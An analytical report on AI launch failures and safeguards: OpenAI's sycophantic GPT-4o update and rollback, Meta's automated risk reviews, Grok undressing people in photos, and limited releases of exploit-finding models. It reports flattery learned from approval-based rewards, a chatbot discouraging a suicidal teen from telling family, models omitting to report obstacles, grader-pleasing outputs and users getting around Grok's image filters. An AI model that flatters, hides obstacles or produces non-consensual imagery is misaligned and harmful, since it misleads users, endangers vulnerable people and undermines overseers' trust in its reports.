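On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began giving ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-4o, the chatbot's default model at the time. Four days later it began to withdraw the update because of sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of OpenAI's two published accounts, the model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had released the update largely because most of the people who tried it early liked it.

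### How training came to reward flattery

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. For each update, engineers train a base model on examples of ideal replies and then use reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, OpenAI scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The weight given to each signal shapes the chatbot's personality.

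For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

In an invented example of how this can happen, an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 on the main signal and 0.9 on user approval.

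| Weight on user approval | Honest reply's total | Flattering reply's total |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 30% | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Suppose two separate changes each add ten points to the weight on approval. An engineer who tests either change alone will find that training still favours the honest reply. Training favours the flattering reply only when the two changes are combined, so engineers have to test the combined model for flattery.

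OpenAI called this diagnosis an early assessment. In its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had similarly attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

### Four checks and an overruled doubt

The update went through four kinds of check before launch.

| Check | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Prepared questions on maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
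| Safety evaluations | Mostly misuse by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Passed |
| Expert testing | Staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves | Some testers thought it "felt" slightly off |
| Small A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small share of users | Users liked it |

None of these checks measured sycophancy. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged it, and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI was also researching emotional reliance on chatbots, but had not turned that research into a launch test. A sycophancy test was clearly feasible, because Anthropic had developed one in 2022 (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*).

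This account draws on *New York Times* interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers made many versions of the update and A/B tested the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores. Users preferred the replies of the winning version, which staff came to call HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. But Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user.

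Accounts differ on how clear the team's warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Three employees told the newspaper that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, the testers had named the problem, although the people who approved the launch may not have read the channel.

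OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call". The decision was easier to defend at the time, because a feeling that a model is slightly off is hard to check, and a company that stopped for every such feeling would release very little. But OpenAI could have delayed the launch briefly and had testers put the same 200 questions to HH and the existing version, shuffle the replies and count the flattering ones. That might have taken a day or two, during which users would still have had a working chatbot.

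### Why the A/B test favoured the wrong version

In an A/B test, a company gives some users a new version and compares their results with those of users on the old one. The rule of three shows that a small trial can miss a rare failure, but HH's flattery was common, so a larger trial would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer. Suppose users prefer the flattering version in 55% of comparisons. The 95% margin of error is about 3 percentage points after 1,000 comparisons and about 0.3 points after 100,000, so the case for launching looks much stronger after the larger trial.

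The test was also a poor check on the training because both relied on user approval. Thumbs-up ratings had helped teach the model to please people, and OpenAI then treated similar ratings as evidence that the model was good. If a company trains a model to raise a score, a high score may only mean that the model found an unwanted way to raise it.

Daily return rates have a similar problem, since people may return to a chatbot because it is useful or because they have become dependent on it. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and run a month-long study of 981 people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that those who used the chatbot most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Unhappy people may use it more, so the finding doesn't prove that heavy use causes harm, but it does mean that OpenAI could not treat higher usage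 as proof that users were better off.

Average ratings can also hide serious harm to a few people. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users. Some of them would have had these symptoms without a chatbot. At that rate, a test group of 10,000 would include about seven such people. If they enjoyed having their delusions confirmed, their ratings would raise the average.

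A small A/B test can detect sycophancy if the company measures it directly. For GPT-5, OpenAI randomly sampled replies from early A/B tests and checked how many were sycophantic.

### The rollback

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began the rollout |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the rollout |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | Monitored use, concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as expected, and changed its system prompt late that night |
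| Monday 28 April | Began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours |
| Friday 2 May | Published its longer account |

OpenAI took the update from a small test to a full release in about a day, at a time when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Users soon complained. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it "has potential". As with Google's AI Overviews, a slower move to full release would probably have drawn the same complaints while exposing far fewer people to the problem. OpenAI had published little about the changes because it expected the update to be subtle.

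The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that accompanies every conversation. OpenAI could change it within hours, but such changes affect behaviour less than retraining does. The full rollback took longer because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

The version OpenAI restored, GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates were sycophantic. In March he had received puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI chose GG because going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. The rollback removed the worst version, but hundreds of millions of people were still using a sycophantic one. A rollback plan should identify an earlier version that doesn't have the fault, even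 if it is less capable.

### Harm to users and the lawsuits

The *New York Times* found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The newspaper describes problems throughout the spring and summer of 2025, so the April update, which was live for only a few days, cannot account for all of these cases.

The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. By November the company faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. Raine had started talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March, before OpenAI released the April update. The newspaper reported that the chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis hotline but also discouraged him from telling his family about his intentions.

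The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT caused these deaths and that OpenAI was legally at fault. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) repeats a further allegation from the Raine filings, that OpenAI's own system card for GPT-5 showed badly inadequate testing. All of these claims remain contested. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, but this doesn't establish what caused any particular death.

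### What the Preparedness Framework covers

OpenAI's frontier safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), already set formal rules for holding back a dangerous model. It covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). Each has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches High in biology, for example, if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to create a known biological threat. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also needs them during development.

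A group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. The company's top leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

The framework tracks a capability if the risk meets five criteria:

- There is a plausible route from the capability to severe harm.
- Tests can measure the capability.
- The harm would be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
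- People could not cause the same harm with the tools available in 2021.
- The harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

Sycophancy meets the second criterion but fits the others poorly. The harm to each user tends to build up over many conversations, and OpenAI can often limit it by changing the model. The framework also focuses on what a model can do, while HH's problem was how it treated people. OpenAI says its other safety work covers less severe harms, so the gap was in its ordinary launch review. The tests that could block a launch there mostly focused on malicious users rather than people who ask for an honest opinion and get flattery.

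OpenAI had changed the framework on 15 April, nine days before the rollout began. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that OpenAI no longer considered mass manipulation a critical risk. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* rejected the company's explanation that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm. The old persuasion category would probably have missed HH anyway, because its highest level described a model persuasive enough to convince almost anyone, whereas a sycophantic model mostly agrees with what the user already thinks.

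OpenAI still uses the three categories. It rated GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, Critical for cybersecurity and High for the other two, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). These ratings don't measure whether the model flatters its users.

### How long OpenAI tests

OpenAI had faced criticism for rushed testing since the first GPT-4o launch, in May 2024. The *Washington Post* reported, in an article reprinted by the Sun Journal, that testers squeezed the Preparedness evaluations into one week. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before those tests began. Three people said some safety team members had felt pressure to meet the launch date.

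A member of the preparedness team told the newspaper that a week was enough to complete the tests, but added, "This (was) just not the best way to do it." The team had rehearsed beforehand and agreed that if the results were alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version it had already tested. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, said the company "didn't cut corners" and would allow more time in future.

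The fallback was a sensible precaution because it let OpenAI respond to a bad result by changing the product without delaying the launch. But reviewers still needed time to recognise a bad result, and the team had warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time for analysis. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) gave the public the details on 8 August, almost three months after the launch.

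On 11 April 2025, two weeks before the update, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to evaluate models, citing eight people familiar with the matter (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* recounted that GPT-4 had received six months of testing and that one current tester called the shorter schedule "reckless". A former technical employee also criticised OpenAI for testing checkpoints, which are intermediate versions of a model, instead of the version it releases.

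According to The Decoder, OpenAI replied that automation had made testing more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation is a good answer for tests that software can score, but a less convincing one for expert testing, because people need time to notice a change of personality and work out what is wrong.

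These reports don't show that haste caused the failure of April 2025. Another month of the same tests would probably have produced the same good scores. Extra time would have helped most after the Model Behavior team raised its doubts, because staff could have built a test to check those doubts.

### What OpenAI promised, and what later system cards show

In its account of 2 May, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems such as hallucination, deception and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to give more weight to expert testers' impressions, add sycophancy tests, consider an "alpha" stage for users who volunteer to try an update early, and announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations. Willison, who had found OpenAI's first account rather thin, compared this one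 to a good report on a service outage.

OpenAI kept its promise about sycophancy tests with its next major model, GPT-5. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports sycophancy scores on a fixed set of conversations of 0.145 for GPT-4o, 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model and 0.040 for its reasoning version. In early A/B tests, GPT-5 gave sycophantic replies 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users.

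OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If it used the same scoring method for the tests, GPT-5 may partly have learned to get good scores from that method, much as HH had learned to get thumbs-up ratings. The card's section on sycophancy lists no score that would have stopped the launch.

GPT-5's system card described emotional dependency as an area OpenAI was still researching. In October 2025 OpenAI added tests for emotional reliance and mental health. That month Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at recognizing mental health problems, but one of the psychiatrists said it could not detect harmful patterns over a long conversation. OpenAI said it had made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations.

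OpenAI still faced commercial pressure to please users. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and in the same month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that his message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

By September 2026 OpenAI was testing long conversations more realistically. In the tests described in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a simulated user responds to whatever the model writes, and OpenAI checks every reply instead of only the last. GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. But the card's chapters on safety, health and alignment have no section on sycophancy, so readers can't easily compare the model with GPT-5 on this. Tests for emotional reliance cover only part of sycophancy,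 since a chatbot can praise a bad business plan without making the user dependent on it.

OpenAI also required GPT-6 Astra to pass alignment evaluations before staff could use it internally. Some behaviour tests can therefore now block a release, although OpenAI introduced them as part of its response to the risks of a model with advanced hacking skills.

GPT-6.2 is a harder case for the promise about deception. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception", which concerns obstacles that stop a model from finishing its work. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both models failed to mention such obstacles more often than GPT-6 Astra did in two tests. OpenAI released both models and added instructions to Codex, its coding tool, that substantially reduced the omissions. A company can launch a model despite a worse score if a safeguard deals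 with the problem, but these instructions protect only people who use Codex.

System cards mostly report test results, so they reveal little about whether an expert's doubts now count for more. At the GPT-6.2 launch, Altman said OpenAI had more work to do to make the models "nice to work with". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, found that most user feedback on Astra was negative. He also thought the model was very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which might not be what the user wanted. If he is right, OpenAI has a problem similar to the one it had with HH, but with an AI grader's approval in place of the user's.

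## Meta's automated risk reviews and Grok's image editing

Before OpenAI released the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, some of its staff talked to the model and could raise doubts. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, was by then moving away from human review. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) describes internal documents, obtained by NPR, in which Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Until shortly before, people had carried out almost all of these reviews, which assess whether a change to a product could expose private data, harm minors or spread false or violent content.

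### Meta's instant decisions

Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and in most cases receives an "instant decision". Software identifies the risks and sets requirements, and the team confirms that it has met them before launch. Under the old process, no update could go out to billions of users until risk assessors had approved it. People still review some projects, such as those that involve new risks or whose teams want more advice. According to a slide NPR saw, the product team decides whether to ask for a human review.

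Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, objected that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and that Meta judges them partly on how fast they launch. He said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". Another former employee thought the plan almost "self-defeating", because outsiders who scrutinise Meta's launches regularly find problems the company should have taken more seriously. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, was more favourable. She said automation could cut duplicated work, as long as people check it.

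Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that people still handled "novel and complex issues", and that it audited the automated decisions. Its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, disputed NPR's account, saying that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta" (IAPP's *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*). He explained that people write rules in advance, for example on when a product must delete data, and software applies them. Anything the software flags, or the rules don't cover, goes to a person.

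Both accounts may be accurate, because people set the rules and software determines which ones apply to a particular product. This works well for data deletion, where the right answer is the same for hundreds of products, but less well when the harm depends on how people will use a feature. A map that shows users where their friends are could comply with every deletion rule and still help a violent former partner find someone. *Does Meta Care About User Safety*, from the privacy group EPIC, similarly argues that assessors have to consider the social context as well as the technology.

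The 90% figure is also compatible with Meta's defence, since a large company makes many trivial changes and nine in ten may well be low risk. NPR's documents showed Meta considering automation in sensitive areas such as AI safety and risks to young people, and Sherman confirmed that AI governance and youth protection would be among the first areas covered. But a sensitive area can include harmless changes, such as a larger font on a safety notice for teenagers. The safety of automated review therefore depends on how reliably the system separates harmless changes from dangerous ones.

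### The system since 2025

In October 2025, Meta cut more than 100 jobs from its risk team. The Week's *Meta layoffs* (2025) reported that people would still review products with high or novel risks, but AI would review low-risk updates and people would audit the results later.

In March 2026, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products described the system in more detail in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (Protti, 2026). Protti says the company conducts tens of thousands of reviews a year; even 20,000 would mean about 80 every working day. The software now fills in much of the paperwork, finds the relevant legal requirements and scans proposals for problems while engineers are still writing the code. In most cases AI does "a first pass" and experts check it for accuracy. Protti doesn't say whether they check every decision before launch or only a sample afterwards,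 though the stated goal is for manual work to be "the fallback — not the default".

Protti calls the reviews faster and more accurate but gives no error rate. For content moderation, a different job, Meta says new AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations. Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that employees told the *Guardian* the change had been "a mess", particularly in languages other than English. Neither claim is good evidence about risk review. A user's appeal often reveals a moderator's mistake within days, but a mistake in risk review may surface months later as harm to users, and people may never trace it back to the questionnaire.

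Some outside checks remain. EPIC's *Letter Calling for FTC Oversight* explains that a 2020 order from the US Federal Trade Commission requires Meta to review each new or modified product that uses consumer data, and to have its programme independently assessed every two years. These duties concern privacy and data security, so they might not catch a feature that harms teenagers in some other way. Meta's headquarters in Ireland still makes decisions about products in the European Union. If that office often changed or stopped features that the software had instantly approved elsewhere, that would suggest the software was too lenient.

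### Why assigning the risk tier becomes the critical step

If a risky product is wrongly rated low-risk and people review every launch, it gets a less thorough review than it should, but the reviewer may still notice the danger. If software approves low-risk launches by itself, no one reviews the product at all. Sending a harmless change to a reviewer wastes a few hours, so a cautious company would set the system to refer projects to people even if many of them turn out to be harmless.

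Suppose Meta carries out 40,000 reviews a year, 800 of them for high-risk products, and the software mistakenly gives 40 of those 800 an instant decision. If it makes no other mistakes, its error rate is only 0.1%, but 5% of the high-risk products launch without human review. Software that called every product low risk would have an error rate of only 2%. Meta would do better to measure and publish the share of high-risk products that the software approves by itself.

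If 36,000 projects received instant decisions and auditors rechecked a random 5%, they would find two of the 40 on average, with a 13% chance of finding none. The products might already be in use by the time of the audit. Auditors could find more by concentrating on projects that involve minors, or on those whose answers fell just short of requiring human review.

Meta could also test the software on past launches. It could take 500 that people had rated high risk, submit their original questionnaires and count how many received an instant decision. If none did, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the share of high-risk launches the software misses at 0.6%. The test would not cover kinds of product that Meta had never launched, or teams that learn which answers avoid a manual review. Software that fills in the answers from the code may make it harder for teams to slant them.

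### How Grok came to undress people

A feature that lets anyone alter photographs of strangers belongs in the highest risk tier. Musk's AI company xAI, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI), makes the chatbot Grok, which has a public account on the social network X. Users could reply to someone's photograph and ask Grok to change it, and Grok would post the result publicly.

xAI added a "Spicy Mode" for sexual content in August 2025, according to TechSpot. Grok's image generation and editing features reached all users in December, according to a lawsuit by the state of Virginia (AsiaOne, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images*, 2026). By the end of the month, many users were asking Grok to undress women and children in photographs or put them in bikinis. On 31 December Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini, and requests rose sharply. Conger,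 Freedman and Thompson (2026) found in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images from then until 8 January, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days.

Grok had some limits on sexual images, and users traded prompts for getting around them. Virginia alleges in a lawsuit that these limits were weak. According to the state, xAI's published instructions told Grok to "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean someone was underage. X also relied on punishment, saying that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. That may deter some users, but the victim's picture may already have spread by the time X suspends an account.

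### How researchers counted the images

Three groups estimated how much of Grok's output was sexual. Bouchaud made one estimate in *Grok Unleashed* for the research organisation AI Forensics. The *New York Times* journalists and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, used later images for theirs.

| Source | Images examined | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | About 20,000, from 25 December to 1 January | 53% showed people in minimal clothing |
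| *New York Times* | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | At least 41% were sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million of the 4.4 million |
| CCDH | A random 20,000, from 11 days starting on 29 December | 65% were sexualised, or about 3 million of 4.6 million |

The *Times* used one AI model to find pictures of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. CCDH's analysis also used AI. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that CCDH counted 12,995 sexualised images in its sample. CCDH also found 101 that appeared to show children, and from these it estimated that there were more than 23,000 in total.

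The sample is so large that sampling error has little effect on the estimate of 3 million. It has more effect on the estimate for images of children, where sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Any mistakes the software made about age would widen that range.

The estimates differ partly because the groups counted different things. CCDH included adults of either sex in underwear or swimwear, so its count would include Musk's picture of himself. None of the percentages measures consent, so they don't distinguish jokes from abuse. But even if only one in ten of the images in the lower estimate showed a real woman who had not consented, Grok would have posted 180,000 such pictures in nine days. The totals also leave out pictures that users made privately in Grok's app or on its website.

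### The limits xAI and X added

On 8 January X restricted image creation by Grok's account to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. According to Virginia's lawsuit, this "simply made that generation profitable". The restriction did make users easier to identify, but paying users could still edit photos of strangers to make them appear undressed.

On 14 January X went further, saying Grok's account would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing for any user, paying or not, in any country. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* adds that Grok would also stop generating pictures of real people in such clothing where the law forbids them. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The app and website still allowed sexual images, and Engadget's *Grok generated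 an estimated 3 million sexualized images* noted reports that the app still undressed real people. In June an investigation found explicit AI-generated content still on Grok's platform, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026).

X first limited who could use the feature, then limited what its most public version would do. The same company's private versions stayed more permissive, so the changes reduced public humiliation sooner than they reduced the creation of the images.

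### The test that would have caught it

An ordinary misuse test would have been enough to find the problem. Testers could have photographed 20 adult volunteers, asked Grok to put each one in a bikini, remove a jacket or make a dress transparent, and counted how often it complied. Even if Grok complied with only 5% of such requests, a test of 100 requests would have had a 99.4% chance of finding at least one failure. Given how many such pictures users obtained, the true rate was probably much higher. Testers in many countries could not lawfully try to make sexual images of children, but they could have checked whether Grok refused to alter clothing in any photograph of a child.

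Testers should have run the same requests through X, the Grok app and the Grok website, and varied the clothing. That would have exposed the gaps that remained after 14 January, including those involving leotards. Testing the model alone would have missed part of the danger. Similar tools already existed, but Grok made this kind of editing easy and published the results on a large social network, sometimes directly under the victim's post. A product reviewer could have proposed keeping edited photographs private until the company knew how people used the feature.

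xAI had another chance to catch the problem in the days before Musk's post, when Grok was posting only about 35,000 images a day. An employee who looked at a random 200 each morning would soon have seen what users were asking for. Usage figures suggested instead that the product was doing well. On 6 January X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images. As with OpenAI's flattering update, popularity was a poor measure of safety.

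### What is known about xAI's review

In its replies, the company describes how it responded to abuse but doesn't say whether anyone tested the editing feature for undressing before launch, what the results were or who approved the feature. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites a *Washington Post* report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of the year. A team that small could not have followed up many complaints, but it could have run the clothing test in an afternoon, so its size doesn't explain why the feature launched as it did.

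Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, offers the harsher explanation that "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature". xAI had marketed Grok from the start as a chatbot that would answer "spicy questions" other systems reject. If Jones is right, a test would have changed little, because managers would have launched despite the result. A written rule against undressing real people would have been more useful than another risk score, if someone had the authority to enforce it.

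SpaceXSI disputes this account. It says explicit images of real people made without their consent have no place on X or in Grok, and that it tests and adjusts its protections "as abusers change tactics". The limits added in January are some evidence that it makes such adjustments, but asking for a bikini is not a new tactic.

EU law also required X to assess its risks. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk assessment reports mentioned Grok, although X had built the chatbot into its service. This differs from the problem at Meta, where the questionnaire could assign a product to the wrong tier. One of X's reports also called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item".

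### Regulators and courts since January

Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans on Grok in January 2026, and other governments opened investigations. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, began an inquiry that could lead to a fine of up to 10% of X's worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater (Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026)). In October, Ofcom warned X that it still had serious concerns about a separate issue, illegal hate and terrorist content, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

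Several lawsuits concern whether the company or the user is responsible for an image. In July xAI sued a South Carolina man whom it accused of using Grok to make child sexual abuse material. It was the company's first such case, and plaintiffs in other suits were arguing that xAI itself was responsible (Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*). xAI has since brought at least two more. Also in July, Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, asked the High Court to order xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc (2026), in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). Both sides could be partly right, since a user can be guilty of a crime that the company could easily have prevented.

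Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on 23 November under state consumer protection laws. Virginia argues that the companies misled the public about their safeguards, including in January, when X announced limits that users could avoid by switching to the app. The state is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation.

The European Commission's investigation was still open in early December 2026, when an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect. Vergnolle doubts that new provisions are the best remedy when regulators have yet to enforce the existing ones. The Commission could use the Grok case to establish that a platform must include a built-in chatbot in its risk assessment.

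## Claude Mythos Preview and Gemini 4 Argon, released first to selected users

By the end of 2025, anyone on X could have Grok alter a stranger's photograph. In 2026, Anthropic and Google were more cautious with two models unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to vetted security experts 13 days before paying customers could use it.

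Both companies chose trusted access because finding weaknesses in software helps both attackers and defenders. A bank's security team and a gang that wants to rob the bank might ask a model to check the same program, in the same words. A filter based only on the request would treat them the same, so the company has to find out who is asking.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Who gained access |
|---|---|---|
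| 7 April | Mythos Preview | 11 launch partners and more than 40 other organisations |
| 2 June | Mythos Preview | About 150 more organisations, once they met security requirements |
| 30 September | Argon | Vetted defenders in Google's Fairwind programme, and the US government |
| 6 October | Mythos 5.1, a successor to Mythos Preview | Security professionals who qualify for one of three levels of access |
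| 13 October | Argon | Developers, businesses, scientists and paying subscribers |

### What Mythos Preview found

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview found within a few weeks thousands of zero-days, which are security flaws that the software's developers don't know about. It found some in every major operating system and web browser. Of the flaws that Anthropic has described in detail, the model found nearly all without human guidance.

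One flaw, unnoticed for 27 years, let an attacker remotely crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another, 16 years old, was in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, to go from ordinary user access to complete control of the machine. Developers have since fixed all of these flaws.

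Automated testing tools had run the faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without catching the problem. By the rule of three, that many clean runs would put the upper bound on the failure rate at 0.6 per million runs, but only for the kinds of input the tools tried. An attacker searches for the rare input that causes a failure, so a flaw that ordinary use would almost never trigger can still be dangerous.

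The benchmark scores were less dramatic. DataNorth's *Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview with focus on cybersecurity* reports that the model scored 83.1% on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, compared with 66.6% for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model. It failed about half as often, but a reviewer could hardly tell from the score alone whether it was too dangerous to release. DataNorth also reports that the model turned 72.4% of the flaws it identified into working exploits, or usable ways to attack the software. Earlier Claude models had consistently failed to do this. This result matters more for a release decision, because someone who knows only that a flaw exists still needs considerable skill to use it.

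Anthropic decided that it needed better safeguards to detect and block the most dangerous outputs before it could offer a model of this class to everyone. It planned to try new ones first on a Claude Opus model that posed less risk. This applies gradual release to the safeguards themselves and lets Anthropic correct mistakes where a failure would do less harm. But attackers gain less from getting past a filter on a weaker model, so a trial with few problems there would be limited evidence that the same filter could protect Mythos Preview.

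In *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, Carvão (2026) called the decision a departure from how companies had released proprietary frontier models until then.

### Project Glasswing's members and terms

Anthropic called the access programme Project Glasswing. The launch partners were the large technology companies Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services, the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom, the network equipment maker Cisco, the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software (software whose code anyone may read and reuse). The other members also build or maintain critical software. They could scan their own code and open-source code, and simulate attacks on their own systems.

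Members had a form of structured access, using the model through Anthropic or a cloud service without receiving its weights. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) announced access through Bedrock on the day of the launch.

Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. After the preview, members would pay $25 for every million tokens (short pieces of text) that the model reads and $125 for every million it writes. If the model read a project's 10 million tokens of code 100 times and wrote 20 million tokens of notes and tests, the bill would be $27,500. A bank could easily pay that, but a group of volunteers probably couldn't. Anthropic therefore let maintainers of open-source software apply through a separate programme, and donated $4 million to organisations that support open-source software and its security.

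By June, members had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic then added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It estimated that, for most members, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic was ranking applicants by how much harm an attack on them could do, much as a review office assigns products to risk tiers.

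In October, Anthropic replaced this hand-picked list with an application process. Security professionals can now apply for one of three levels of access to its most capable models, with filters that block less of their work. Glasswing members move to a level called Specialized Access.

### How much a head start is worth

If defenders get the model first, they can patch flaws before attackers have anything as good. The benefit depends on how quickly they do so. In June Anthropic wrote that the model found flaws so easily that the bottleneck was now verifying, disclosing and patching them. Its announcement said how many flaws members had found, but not how many they had patched.

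Suppose members have a list of 10,000 serious flaws, fix 40 a day and find no new ones. The table shows how many would remain when attackers get an equally good model.

| Length of head start | Flaws repaired | Flaws remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 13 days | 520 | 9,480 |
| 90 days | 3,600 | 6,400 |
| 180 days | 7,200 | 2,800 |
| 250 days | 10,000 | 0 |

A repair also protects only the customers who install it. A hospital may put off an update for months because installing it means switching off equipment, and meanwhile attackers can use the published repair to work out roughly where the flaw is. Anthropic said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and getting the repaired software into use.

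The argument also assumes that attackers would find mostly the same flaws as defenders. Repairing 250 serious flaws leaves attackers far fewer to exploit if a large program has 300, but changes very little if it has 30,000. Nobody knows which case is closer for most software. The 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD shows that even careful people had missed some, but it doesn't show how many are left. New code adds more, so some members also use Mythos Preview to check software before they release it.

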